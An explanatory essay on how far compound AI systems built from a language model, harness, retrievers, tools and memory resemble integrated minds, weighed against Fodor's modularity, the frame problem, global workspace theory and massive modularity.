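# How far AI systems built from many parts resemble integrated minds

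## What current AI systems are made of and what integration means

Most AI systems in everyday use in 2026 combine a language model with ordinary software. The model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. The software supplies the model's instructions, carries out searches and runs programs on request, keeps records and determines when to call the model again. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades over how far a human or animal mind is one general system and how far it is a collection of specialised ones, and much the same argument now applies to these machines. A model joined to a search engine, a memory store and a controlling program might amount to something like an integrated mind, or it might be a series of parts that pass results along. This dispute is about how cognition is organised,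 and a person can take either side without having a view on whether the machines feel anything.

Such an assembly is usually called a *compound AI system*, a term that dates from early 2024, when Matei Zaharia and colleagues used it in a post for Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, a laboratory at the University of California. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) restates their definition as any system that tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components. This is loose, since a single neural network also has many interacting components. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025) instead distinguishes models from compound systems by how they are trained. A system is a model if one training routine sets all its parameters, however many boxes its diagram has, and a compound system if some of the work on the data happens outside that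 routine. By this test, a template that rewrites a user's question before the model receives it is enough to make the whole system compound.

### Inside the model

Before a language model processes a sentence, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each labeled with an integer. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, had twelve layers. This design is called the transformer, and the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes two operations that every layer performs.

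One is attention, which moves information between tokens. The word "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about money as in a sentence about a river, and only the neighbouring words can separate the two meanings. So for each token the layer computes a query (what this position needs), a key (what it has to offer) and a value (the content it will hand over). It compares the query with the keys, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

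Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and dₖ is the length of a key. Dividing the scores by the square root of dₖ keeps them from growing so large that training stalls. Each layer runs several attention "heads" in parallel, each with its own learned numbers, so one can process grammar while another links pronouns to what they refer to. In a model that generates text, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

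The other operation is a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately and refines it. Neither operation overwrites what came in. The layer adds its result to the existing vector, so that if hₗ is the vector for one token after layer l, and Fₗ stands for everything the layer computes,

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The final vector is the original one plus everything the layers added, so layer 30 can still use what layer 3 added without the layers between having to pass it on. The residual stream is the closest of these parts to a common record, but each token has its own stream, and only attention moves information between streams.

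The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the stack again to get the next. The weights stay fixed throughout. Engineers chose how the layers connect, but training determined what each layer passes to the one above it.

Many current models replace the feed-forward network in each layer with a pool of smaller ones called experts. *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a small router scores all the experts against the token's current vector, the top few run, and the layer takes a weighted sum of their outputs. The model can therefore hold far more parameters than it uses on any one token. No one assigns the experts subjects, and the router chooses among them afresh for every token in every layer. When rumours spread that GPT-4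 worked this way, observers argued over whether it was one model or eight. Schiestle and Imbrie answer that it is a single model if the router and experts were trained together, but a compound system if a separate gate distributes work among eight independently trained networks.

For images, developers add a vision encoder and a projector. The encoder turns the image into vectors, and the projector, a small network, maps those vectors into the space the word vectors occupy. The resulting vision tokens join the text tokens in one sequence, and the language model processes both in the same way. The router receives no label marking which tokens came from an image. Even so, *MoMoVL* (2026) counted the tokens sent to each expert and found that some experts received more of the image tokens and others more of the text tokens. Only an intervention can establish how much this difference matters to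 what the model can do.

### Around the model

Retrieval gives a language model text that its weights store poorly or not at all. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, describe the standard procedure. Software cuts a document collection into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector for an index. The embedding model also turns each incoming question into a vector, and the retriever picks the chunks whose vectors point in the most similar direction. A program then places the text of those chunks beside the question in the language model's input. The language model receives only text, not the retriever's representation of the question, so it has to form its own. Schiestle and Imbrie cite OneGen, a design from researchers at Ant Group that removes this duplication by searching with the language model's internal representation of the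 question.

A tool call is structured text in which the model names a tool and gives its arguments. The model cannot run the tool itself, so a separate program recognises the request, runs the tool and adds the output to the model's next input. Memory also relies partly on outside software. The weights hold long-term knowledge, which only further training can change, and the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call, serves as working memory. Anything else the system needs to keep must go in an external store of logs, facts or notes, and software fetches items from it when they seem relevant.

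The program that does all this is called the scaffold, or harness. Van Duijn and colleagues summarize the relation as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where an agent is a system that acts, observes the effect and adjusts. A scaffold can also run several agents at once. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an "Agent Swarm" that splits a complex task into sub-problems and works on them in parallel.

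It helps to see how differently the joints inside and outside the model work. Lee and colleagues write a compound system as a graph in which each component i computes

Yᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ; Θᵢ)

where fᵢ may be a model call, a retrieval step or a tool, and Θᵢ holds its settings, which can be numbers such as weights or text such as a prompt. The input Xᵢ is the outputs of whichever components currently feed into i, joined end to end. Inside a transformer, contributions add up in a vector space that training shaped for all the layers together. Between components they sit one after another in a document, and if anything is to combine them it has to be the next component that processes the document.

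### One request through a deployed agent

Codex is OpenAI's programming agent, and its command-line version runs on the user's own computer. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) traced how this version handles a small request to add an architecture diagram to the README, the file that introduces a software project.

| Step | What acts | What crosses | Learned or written |
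|---|---|---|---|
| Build the prompt | Harness, then OpenAI's server | Standing instructions, tool descriptions, permissions, current folder, the user's sentence | Written |
| Work out what to do | Model | Tokens in; reasoning and a call to the shell tool out, with the command `cat README.md` | Learned |
| Run the command | Harness and the computer's shell | The command goes out, the file's text comes back | Written |
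| Extend the record | Harness | The old prompt plus the reasoning, the call and the output | Written |
| Continue, for as many rounds as the task needs | Model and harness in turn | More calls, more outputs, edits to the file | Choice of action learned, execution written |
| Finish | Model, then harness | A message reporting the new diagram, with no tool call in it | Message learned; the rule that it ends the turn written |

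Codex's requests are stateless, meaning that it sends the whole conversation history with every call instead of relying on the server to store it. Each new prompt therefore begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Later steps can take account of earlier ones because the harness keeps this record and the model processes it again, though caching spares the server much of the recomputation. The harness cannot read the whole record, because the model's reasoning is encrypted and only OpenAI's server can decrypt it.

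The record also has to fit in the context window, even though an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the conversation exceeds a set length, Codex compacts it. An early version asked the model for a summary and used that as the new starting point. The current version calls a service that returns a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that Bolin says preserves the model's "latent understanding" of what came before. The model can't use anything compaction drops unless it enters the context again, for example when the model reopens a file.

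In Bolin's example, the user then complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed, and a new turn begins with everything so far included in the prompt.

### How much has moved into the weights

In 2024, most of a compound system's behaviour came from programmers, who wrote the prompts and fixed the order of the steps. Developers have since trained much of that behaviour into the models. Schiestle and Imbrie call this system-to-model innovation and trace it back to programs that play Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used a single network for both jobs and beat AlphaGo 100 games to nil. The merger was only one of several changes, since AlphaGo Zero also learned entirely by playing itself, without records of human games. Step-by-step reasoning also moved into the model. It began as a prompting technique, and OpenAI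 later made it the default in its o1 model through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

Tool use is now the clearest case. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a training stage that begins to teach models to act with tools before the usual instruction and reward training. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on a family of models from the chip maker NVIDIA, gives details of training with visual tools such as cropping, zooming and counting objects. The developers kept only problems that were nearly impossible to solve without the tools, rewarded correct answers, and penalised duplicate or malformed tool calls. After this training, a model can decide when to zoom in without a programmer's instructions, though a programmer still supplies the zoom function.

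Moonshot's Kimi K3, released with public weights in July 2026, shows where these trends lead. According to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion, under four percent, are active at a time; the router in effect selects 16 of 896 experts for each token. The model processes images natively and has a context window of a million tokens. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train it on long agentic tasks, in sandboxes (sealed-off practice computers) that kept their state as the work went on. According to the launch announcement, Kimi (2026), the layers now retrieve selectively from what earlier layers produced, instead of accumulating everything uniformly in the residual stream.

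The same announcement warns that K3's output "may become highly unstable" if a harness fails to pass back the full history of K3's reasoning, or if a user switches to K3 in the middle of another model's session. K3's training always included that history. This bears on where the model ends, because the weights can come to depend on a link that a programmer wrote. K3 and its scaffold are separate pieces of software, but a list of parts would not show that training has fitted K3 to the scaffold.

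Some developers also train parts separately and then combine them. The K2-Horizon team trained experts in different domains, then merged their weights into one model in a few minutes. These experts were whole models, unlike the small networks behind a router, and different groups could train them on different computer clusters. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model trained with twelve domain specialists as its teachers. Schiestle and Imbrie's criterion is hard to apply to such models, because each is one network with one set of weights, yet no single training routine produced what it can do.

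### Module, encapsulation, specialisation

In the broad sense, a module is a part of a mind or system that is specialised, which means it contributes mainly to one kind of task, whatever information it can use. Some authors define the term more narrowly. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory, a module is also encapsulated, which means that while it works it cannot use information held elsewhere in the system, even when that information would help.

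Evidence that a component is specialised does not show whether it is encapsulated, meaning cut off from information elsewhere in the system. A search tool that receives only a query string is encapsulated with respect to the conversation. If the user explained three messages earlier that "Mercury" means the planet, but the model leaves that out of the query, the tool may return pages about the metal. By contrast, an expert inside a transformer layer may respond mostly to image tokens and still not be encapsulated, because the vector it receives already carries information that attention has gathered from the rest of the input.

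### Four senses of integration

"Integration" covers at least four things that can come apart. These are working distinctions, and real systems blur them.

*Shared access to information* means that information obtained by one part becomes available to the others. Global workspace theory, which describes the mind as many specialised processes connected by a common broadcast, treats this as central. Codex has shared access in only one direction, because every later step of the model can use the text of the README once it is in the prompt, but the shell receives only a command.

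*Common control* means that one process sets the goal, decides which part works next and settles conflicts. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes compound systems in which explicit program logic has this role, determining which component handles an input, what context that component gets and how the results combine. Codex divides this role. The model chooses the next action, the harness enforces permissions and ends the turn, and a fixed order of priority ranks the system's instructions above the developer's and the developer's above the user's.

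*Shared learning* means that experience in one part changes the others. This happens throughout a transformer during training, because a single error signal passes back through all its layers and adjusts them together. Lee and colleagues explain that the signal can't continue into search engines or code interpreters, because it can pass only through mathematically smooth operations. Reinforcement learning improves how a model uses a search engine but leaves the search engine unchanged. Extending shared learning beyond a single network takes deliberate engineering. TextGrad, for example, has one language model criticise the system's answer and others convert the criticism into new prompts for each component. SysDPO trains a language model and an image generator together on preferences about their joint output.

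Integration can mean *abilities that vary together*. Across many people, animals or AI systems, those that do well on one kind of task also tend to do well on others. This is a statistical pattern in a population, so examining the wiring of a single system can't reveal it.

Any claim about integration also has to specify which system it describes. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a capacity missing from a bare model may appear once the model has a harness. For example, language models that failed to coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi played reasonably well when developers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. Similarly, a model may be integrated while a team of agents built from it is not.

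Two copies of one model answering two customers at the same moment share all their learning, because their weights are identical, and a better version of the model would improve both. But neither copy can access the other's conversation, and no common process directs them. A research assistant made from a separately trained retriever and language model is nearly the reverse. Information flows from the retriever to the model and one script controls both, but the model's mistakes never change the retriever, and a better retriever will improve the assistant's answers about last week's news without changing its arithmetic. Suppose a hundred companies build such assistants, and the richer ones buy better retrievers and better models. Scores on news questions and arithmetic will then be correlated across the hundred products, even though the retriever plays no part in arithmetic.

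## The case that thought depends on central, shared processing

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor argued that perception and the parsing of sentences are handled by modules with no access to most of what a person knows, whereas forming a belief can draw on all of it. A search tool is under the same restriction as these modules when it receives the word "Mercury" without the conversation around it. It can work perfectly and still return pages about the wrong thing. If Fodor was right, a collection of specialised parts becomes a mind only when something at the centre can use whatever the parts produce.

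### Perception as the work of modules

Fodor listed nine marks of a module, and a system counts as a module if it has most of them to a fair degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) illustrates them. A module handles a narrow subject, such as faces or the grammar of sentences. It runs whether or not the person wants it to, so an English speaker can't hear English as mere noise. It is also fast. People who repeat speech aloud while listening lag about a quarter of a second behind, or roughly one syllable. A module's output is fairly simple, such as "dog" rather than "proton", and the person can't observe its intermediate steps through introspection. It occupies fixed circuitry in the brain, develops on a regular schedule in childhood, and can break down alone, as when brain damage leaves someone unable to recognise faces but otherwise normal.

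The remaining mark is encapsulation, which Fodor treated as close to essential. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point inward on one line and outward on the other. They still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. The measurement changes what the viewer believes but does not affect the process that computes how long the lines look. Encapsulation also helps explain speed, since a process that uses little information has less to do.

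Critics of this half of the theory cite cases in which outside information does seem to affect perception. When a cough replaces the first sound of a word ending in "eel", listeners hear "wheel" if the sentence goes on to mention an axle and "peel" if it mentions an orange. People who see one flash of light while hearing two beeps report two flashes, and it is hard to name a single module that would handle both sight and sound. Other cases have held up less well. People who threw a heavy ball at a target judged the target to be farther away than people who threw a light ball did, but the effect disappeared when experimenters asked only how far away the target looked. The effort had apparently changed their judgement and not their sight. Outside information may still affect perception more than Fodor allowed, but that would not weaken his claim that thought is open to such information.

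### Why belief does not fit in a module

Fodor called belief formation *isotropic*, meaning that anything a person knows may bear on anything else. One of the encyclopedia's examples links solar physics to evolutionary theory. In the 1860s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years. Darwin's theory seemed to need more time than that, so the calculation counted as evidence against it until physicists discovered that nuclear reactions power the Sun. Someone designing a biology module in 1850 would have had no reason to connect it to solar physics.

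Fodor also called belief formation *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that people judge a hypothesis partly by how well all their beliefs would fit together if they accepted it. Suppose you left your keys on the hall table and they are gone. "My sister borrowed them" and "solid objects sometimes vanish" would both explain the empty table. The first leaves nearly all your other beliefs in place, while the second would force you to revise your beliefs about furniture, bank vaults and physics. Simplicity and conservatism of this kind are properties of the whole set of beliefs, so a module that held only facts about keys could not measure them.

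The argument is that central systems form beliefs, and forming beliefs is isotropic and Quinean. A process with either property needs access to information from anywhere in the mind. Modules are encapsulated, so by definition they lack that access, and central systems are therefore not modules.

Fodor modelled belief on science, and *On Fodor's Problem* objects that this makes individual thought look harder than it is. Science is public, supported by books and diagrams, and changes over months or centuries, while a person thinks privately and in seconds or minutes. This objection weakens the analogy more than the argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on modularity points out, the argument needs central processes to be only relatively global, and the example of the missing keys meets that standard without any science. Defenders of massive modularity, who hold that the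 mind is specialised throughout, respond differently, by letting modules use some outside information. But Fodor's conclusion was about modules in his own sense, and these no longer qualify.

### The frame problem

Fodor was gloomy about his own conclusion because he thought that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it. His main reason for thinking this was the frame problem, the difficulty of finding what is relevant without searching everything.

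The problem began as a technical one in 1969, when the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted to describe actions in logic. One rule might state that painting an object changes its colour, and another that moving it changes its position. But it doesn't follow from these rules that a chair painted blue is still blue after someone carries it into the garden. The programmer has to add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N extra statements, so a robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000. Logicians have more or less solved this technical version by formalising a default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary.

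The philosophers' version of the frame problem has lasted longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard and has to update its beliefs. The cup has moved and the teapot has not, but any spoon resting in the cup has moved too. Telling the robot to consider only what is relevant doesn't help much, because relevance depends on the job. It matters that the cup is now within reach of the pot if the robot is making tea, but the bare patch of shelf matters more if it is cleaning the cupboard.

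Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, made the point with a robot that must fetch an object from a room. The object is on a wagon with a time bomb. The first model pulls the wagon out without inferring that the bomb will come too. Its designers build a second model that works out all the consequences of an action beforehand. The bomb explodes after this model has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls and while it is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. A third model separates relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It also blows up, because it is busy adding thousands of irrelevant ones to a list of things to ignore.

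Part of this difficulty comes from imagining a slow search. Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, observe that the time to find an item in a well-organised store grows only with the logarithm of the store's size, so searching a billion items takes about thirty comparisons. But fast lookup requires knowing what to look up. A search engine can list every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the frame problem notes, but it is a mystery how anyone works out that bananas and mandolins matter to the task.

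The retrievers in current AI systems have the same gap. They fetch passages that resemble the question, and a question about whether natural selection had enough time resembles a passage on fossils far more than one on the Sun's heat. The language model can request solar physics if it has learned that the two subjects are connected, and it probably has, since many books discuss the episode. A connection that nobody has written about is harder to find. Fodor and Dennett were describing machines that store beliefs as separate sentences. Trained networks do not store their knowledge that way, so philosophers disagree about how much of the problem applies to them. It applies fairly directly to a network that keeps its notes in an external text store.

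### Specialists around a shared workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars described the centre differently in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988). In global workspace theory, many specialised processes run in parallel and compete to place information in a small common store, and whatever gets in is broadcast to all of them. Advocates often compare the store to a lit stage in front of an audience of specialists. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues later developed a version for the brain, in which long-range neurons carry the broadcast. In their account, information enters the workspace when one pattern of activity suddenly dominates the workspace neurons and suppresses its rivals, an event they call ignition.

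Shanahan and Baars use this design to answer Fodor. They think he assumes a single central process that checks passive sources one at a time. Someone who sees an elephant in an inkblot would then have to ask whether it is a face, then a butterfly, and so on. In a workspace, a process that responds to elephant shapes is always running, and its result enters the store if the blot excites it strongly enough. All the specialists test their own relevance at the same time, so no central process has to search through everything.

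This proposal addresses how much computation the search takes better than it addresses what makes a memory relevant. Shanahan and Baars concede that the inkblot example involves likeness, not true analogy. They turn to computer models such as MAC/FAC (short for "many are called, few are chosen") to explain analogy. MAC/FAC runs a crude filter that takes little computation over the whole memory, then compares the structure of the few memories that pass in detail. The filter can still discard the right memory if few of its surface features mark it as relevant. A workspace lets such a memory reach the rest of the mind once something has picked it out.

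Most of the evidence for a workspace in people comes from comparing information that a person notices with similar information that the person doesn't. In a 2001 brain-imaging study by Dehaene and colleagues, words that participants saw too briefly to notice activated only visual word areas, while the same words, when noticed, also activated wide areas of parietal and frontal cortex. Baars reports that seeing "dog" without noticing it makes it easier to recognise "puppy" a few seconds later, but unnoticed two-word compounds such as "potato soup" have no such effect, which suggests that combining two meanings requires the workspace. Because these comparisons are all between states of one kind of brain, they are good evidence that wide availability of information goes with flexible use of it in people, but weaker evidence about what a differently built system would need.

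Baars proposed the theory as an account of consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that some researchers read it more modestly, as a theory of how information becomes available for wide use. That reading is enough for asking how cognition is organised.

To apply the theory to machines, someone has to specify what counts as a workspace. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues did so in 2023, in what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, call the most influential recent treatment. They set four conditions:

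- *Modules.* The system has several specialised parts that can work at the same time.
- *Bottleneck.* The workspace holds less than the modules can jointly supply, and an attention mechanism selects what enters.
- *Global broadcast.* Every module can use what is in the workspace.
- *State-dependent selection.* What is in the workspace now affects what enters next, so that the system can consult its modules one after another on a complex task.

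Suppose you are reading a novel and smell faint smoke. Your brain is processing smells, sounds and the text at the same time, and the smell displaces the plot from the workspace. Memory can now supply the reason, that you left bread under the grill, and the systems that control movement can start you towards the kitchen. A quiet crackle that you would have missed a minute ago now enters the workspace because of what it already contains.

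"Module" here has its broad sense, not Fodor's. According to Samuels (2026), in *Modularity*, the broad sense is also the typical one in cognitive science. The specialists may be open to outside information, and the broadcast condition requires them to be.

### What the two theories imply for an assembled system

By Fodor's standard, most of the components around a language model are modules and will stay modules. A calculator receives an expression, a search engine receives a query, and a typical vision encoder processes a picture before any of the user's words can affect it. Adding more of these components gives a central system more to draw on, but only the language model could be that central system. Attention lets any token in the context window bear on any later one, so nothing in the window is ruled out in advance, as isotropy requires. But a note in an external store can't count for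 or against a hypothesis until software fetches it, so the system never weighs a belief against everything it holds, only against what its weights and current prompt supply.

Workspace theory emphasizes how the parts of a system communicate. Codex does poorly by this standard because its shell receives only commands from the model. Its tools also don't compete for access to a workspace. They run only when the model calls them, so the arrangement looks much more like the picture Shanahan and Baars attribute to Fodor than like their own. The system could still contain a workspace inside the trained network. According to *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026), researchers reported that year that they had found representations there with some hallmarks of a workspace.

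An engineer who accepted Fodor's view would therefore try to improve the language model or widen what it can take into account at one time. One who accepted workspace theory would start with the scaffold, and make the tools and memory stores respond to what the rest of the system is doing.

### Turning a language agent into a workspace

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, if global workspace theory is true, changes to the scaffold would be enough to make a system conscious. Most of their argument is about architecture and can be assessed separately from the claim about consciousness.

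They start from a system that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023, in which agents live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a *memory stream*, a text file that records what it observes along with its beliefs, goals and plans. The language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) gives every entry a score for importance. When the agent has to act, a retrieval function ranks the entries by a weighted sum,

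score = w₁ · importance + w₂ · recency + w₃ · relevance

and only the entries near the top go into the model's prompt. The agent also pauses to "reflect": the model poses questions about recent events, answers them, and adds the answers to the stream. At the end of each day it writes a plan for the next.

Much of this resembles a workspace. One stream serves perception, planning and action, and the model reworks its contents. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find that it lacks competition for entry. Everything the agent perceives or infers goes into the stream, and selection happens only at retrieval, which determines what the model will process. It is also doubtful that the agents have separate modules that could compete, since one stream handles everything.

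Their remedy splits the stream into three modules, one for perception, one for beliefs, and one for desires and plans, with a central workspace between them. The modules work in parallel. Perception rates each observation for salience, while the other two score their own entries and draw inferences from them. At intervals, a *competition function* passes a limited number of items to the workspace, for example 50. Ten of these are the most salient observations, and the other forty are the beliefs, desires and plans that rank highest on importance, recency and relevance to the current situation. A *refresh function* can then rank the new items together with those already in the workspace and keep the top 50 overall.

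Such an agent might be planning a party when its stove catches fire. The fire is salient, so it takes one of the ten places. The belief that there is an extinguisher under the sink scored low while the agent was choosing music, but the fire makes it relevant. It enters in the next round, and some of the party plans drop out.

| Condition | Agents of Park and colleagues | Proposed redesign |
|---|---|---|
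| Modules | Doubtful, since one stream handles everything | Perception, beliefs, desires and plans |
| Bottleneck | On the way out of the store only | On the way in, 50 items at a time |
| Global broadcast | All processing draws on the one stream | To beliefs and to desires and plans, but not to perception |
| State-dependent selection | The situation affects what the model retrieves | The situation affects forty of the fifty places |

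The redesign does not fully meet the broadcast condition as Butlin, Long and colleagues state it, because no information returns to perception. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the condition is too strong. They argue that adding a one-way input to a conscious being would not stop it from being conscious, so broadcast to "sufficiently many" modules should be enough. They also doubt that the workspace needs a fixed limit, since a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would presumably still be conscious, and of more things. These intuitions may be right about consciousness, but they don't transfer easily to integration, which comes in degrees. An agent whose perception is unaffected by its current thoughts is less integrated than one that looks harder at the stove because it has just remembered the oil on top of it.

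### The objection that a text buffer is a workspace in name only

A critic could accept the whole design and still deny that it contains a workspace. The store is a list of sentences, the competition is a sorting step, and a programmer chose the weights and the number 50. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini stress that "hard-coded rules" organise the agent. Far simpler systems can also meet such conditions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a network of about five neurons that comes close, and *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes one with two peripheral neurons and a small recurrent workspace that meets the theory's functional criteria. *AI and Consciousness* calls this the Problem of Minimal Instantiation. If five neurons are nearly enough, we learn little about how mind-like an agent is from its passing the test.

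History offers a good answer to the complaint about hand-written rules, because global workspace theory itself grew out of systems that programmers wrote by hand. *Global workspace theory of consciousness* (Baars, 2005) traces the theory to the AI pioneer Allen Newell and co-workers, who used a "blackboard" on which separate knowledge sources could cooperate to solve problems that none could solve alone. Shanahan and Baars suggest that each process could rate its own relevance numerically and a winner-takes-all rule could admit the highest-rated one, which is very nearly the competition function. They require a state that can influence many different specialists at once and that each specialist can help to change, and they warn against picturing the brain's workspace as a buffer that stores copies of messages. A list of sentences could still meet their requirement if the specialists respond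 to what is on it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond to the point about tiny networks by suggesting that a conscious system may also need to be able to represent things, to think or to act, and they argue that language agents can do all of these. This is a reasonable defence of their claim about consciousness, but a much weaker defence of the workspace, because the capacities that separate the agent from the five neurons come mostly from the language model, which was there before anyone rearranged the scaffold.

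A related difficulty is that the three modules may be too similar to need a workspace. Human vision and memory have different skills, so a broadcast gives each of them something it could not have produced itself. In the redesigned agent, one language model can do the processing for perception, belief and planning, so the modules have different instructions and records but the same learned knowledge. A single call to the model with all the records in its prompt might work as well as the workspace. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini allow for different models in different roles, and in that version the workspace would contribute more.

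Engineers have begun to build agents along these lines. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* lists the Unified Mind Model of 2025, an autonomous agent designed around the theory, and Global Workspace Agents of 2026, in which events trigger a broadcast among language-model agents of different kinds. It also points out a weakness in how researchers evaluate trained workspace models. They measure performance, or remove the workspace and see what gets worse. A drop in performance shows that the system depends on the workspace, but not what information the workspace carries, since a module might fail simply because its usual input is missing. A more informative test would change one item in the workspace, from "the stove is on fire" to "the stove is off", and check whether the agent's beliefs and plans both change to match.

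## The case that minds are assemblies of specialised parts

In Fodor's theory, modules surround a general-purpose centre. In the 1990s several researchers proposed that the mind has no such centre and, as *Modularity in Cognition* recounts, that modules might also carry out reasoning, judgement and decision making. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby and the anthropologist Dan Sperber were among the first to argue for this idea, called massive modularity, and the philosopher Peter Carruthers gave it its fullest defence in *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006). If it is true, nobody can object to an AI system simply because it consists of a language model, a search engine and a notebook, since a person would be an assembly too.

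### A looser kind of module

The theory needs a weaker definition of a module than Fodor's. Carruthers, in *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, starts from the everyday sense of a module as a separable part with its own function. A hi-fi is modular if its owner can buy the tape deck without the CD player. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carruthers first keeps at most five of Fodor's nine marks of a module and then drops three more, which leaves parts that can break down separately and whose inner workings the rest of the mind can't observe.

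Carruthers also weakens encapsulation, requiring only that a module lack access to some outside information. One example is a simple module for deciding what to do. It takes the animal's strongest desire, perhaps for water, and looks for a belief of the form "if I do this, I will get water". If the animal can take that action here and now, it does. Otherwise the module looks for a way to make the action possible, and if it finds none within a fixed number of steps, it moves on to the next desire. Any belief might be useful, so the module's input is unrestricted, but it can do very little with the beliefs it receives.

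A retriever is a module by the hi-fi test, and so is a language model that developers can replace without changing the scaffold. Kimi K3 is less clear, because its output can become unstable when a harness doesn't return its earlier reasoning to it.

Carruthers argues that a definition this loose does not make the theory trivial, because it still rules something out. Personal memory, for example, might have been so entangled with everything else that no injury could remove it alone. In *Massively Modular Models of Mind*, he arrives at his definition by asking what kind of module the arguments for modularity support, so the theory depends heavily on those arguments.

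### Why evolution might favour specialists

Cosmides and Tooby argue that our ancestors repeatedly faced the same problems, such as finding food, shelter and mates. They claim that specialised devices solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones, so natural selection should have produced a mind made of many specialised devices, like a Swiss Army knife. The philosopher Richard Samuels doubts that specialised devices have this advantage, because a few general devices with access to a library of specialised programs might do just as well. Current AI agents resemble his alternative, with one general model drawing on many tools, and their success suggests that a system can solve a wide range of problems without a mind built from specialised devices.

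In his own argument from design, Carruthers notes that complex organisms evolve bit by bit, which he thinks is possible only if selection can change one part without disturbing the others. Engineers rely on the same property when they upgrade a retriever without changing the model. But organisms often lack it. Having two lungs, for example, depends on the same developmental processes that make the body symmetrical, and similar constraints seem to prevent one brain area from changing size independently of the rest. *Structural flaws* (2008) adds that even if a modular mind were the best design, it wouldn't follow that evolution had produced one.

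Another argument is that animal minds are modular and human minds are gradual extensions of them. Wilson (2008), in *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink*, objects that many extensions could together remove a feature that no single extension would remove.

The argument most relevant to machines concerns computation. Carruthers concludes that each process in the mind must lack access to some of what the mind knows, because no process has time to consult all of it. But access doesn't require exhaustive search, because a process can quickly look up one item in a well-organised store without checking the rest.

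Direct evidence for modules in central thought is also thin. Researchers have proposed a module for reasoning about social exchange, but people who struggle with such reasoning also have other social impairments. Massive modularity is therefore unproven, but a defender of compound AI systems doesn't need to prove it. If nobody has shown that human thought has a general centre, a machine that lacks one is not clearly defective.

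### Minsky's society

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had reached a similar view by thinking about programs. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he proposed that intelligence comes from many simple agents, none of them intelligent. When a child stacks blocks, an agent called Builder activates one called Add, which activates others that find a block, grasp it and put it on the tower, though none of these agents understands what a tower is. On this account, no component of a child understands the whole task, which offers a reply to the objection that no component of an AI system does.

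But a society of parts is not automatically more capable than one of its members. Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, tested groups of identical small language models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, then N copies that vote are worth roughly

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. With ρ at 0.2, ten copies are worth about 3.6 independent voters, and no number of copies is worth more than five. Ferreira treats this as a conservative estimate, because scattered wrong answers may fail to outvote the right one. Letting the copies debate, share a blackboard or revise one another's work in a chain did no better than voting at the same cost. Minsky's agents have different jobs, so these results bear more on swarms built from one model than on his theory.

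### How specialists could share a thought

The main objection to massive modularity is that people can combine ideas from any subjects. If one module handles shapes and another handles colours, it is unclear which of them could produce the thought "left of the blue wall". Fodor raised the related problem that whatever sends each piece of information to the right module would itself have to deal with every subject.

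The evolutionary psychologist Clark Barrett answers the routing problem with an analogy to enzymes, which float among many molecules and bind only to those that fit. Perceptual systems could likewise pool their results in a common workspace, where each specialist responds to whatever matches its template. This is close to Baars's theory, so a mind made entirely of specialists could still have a global workspace.

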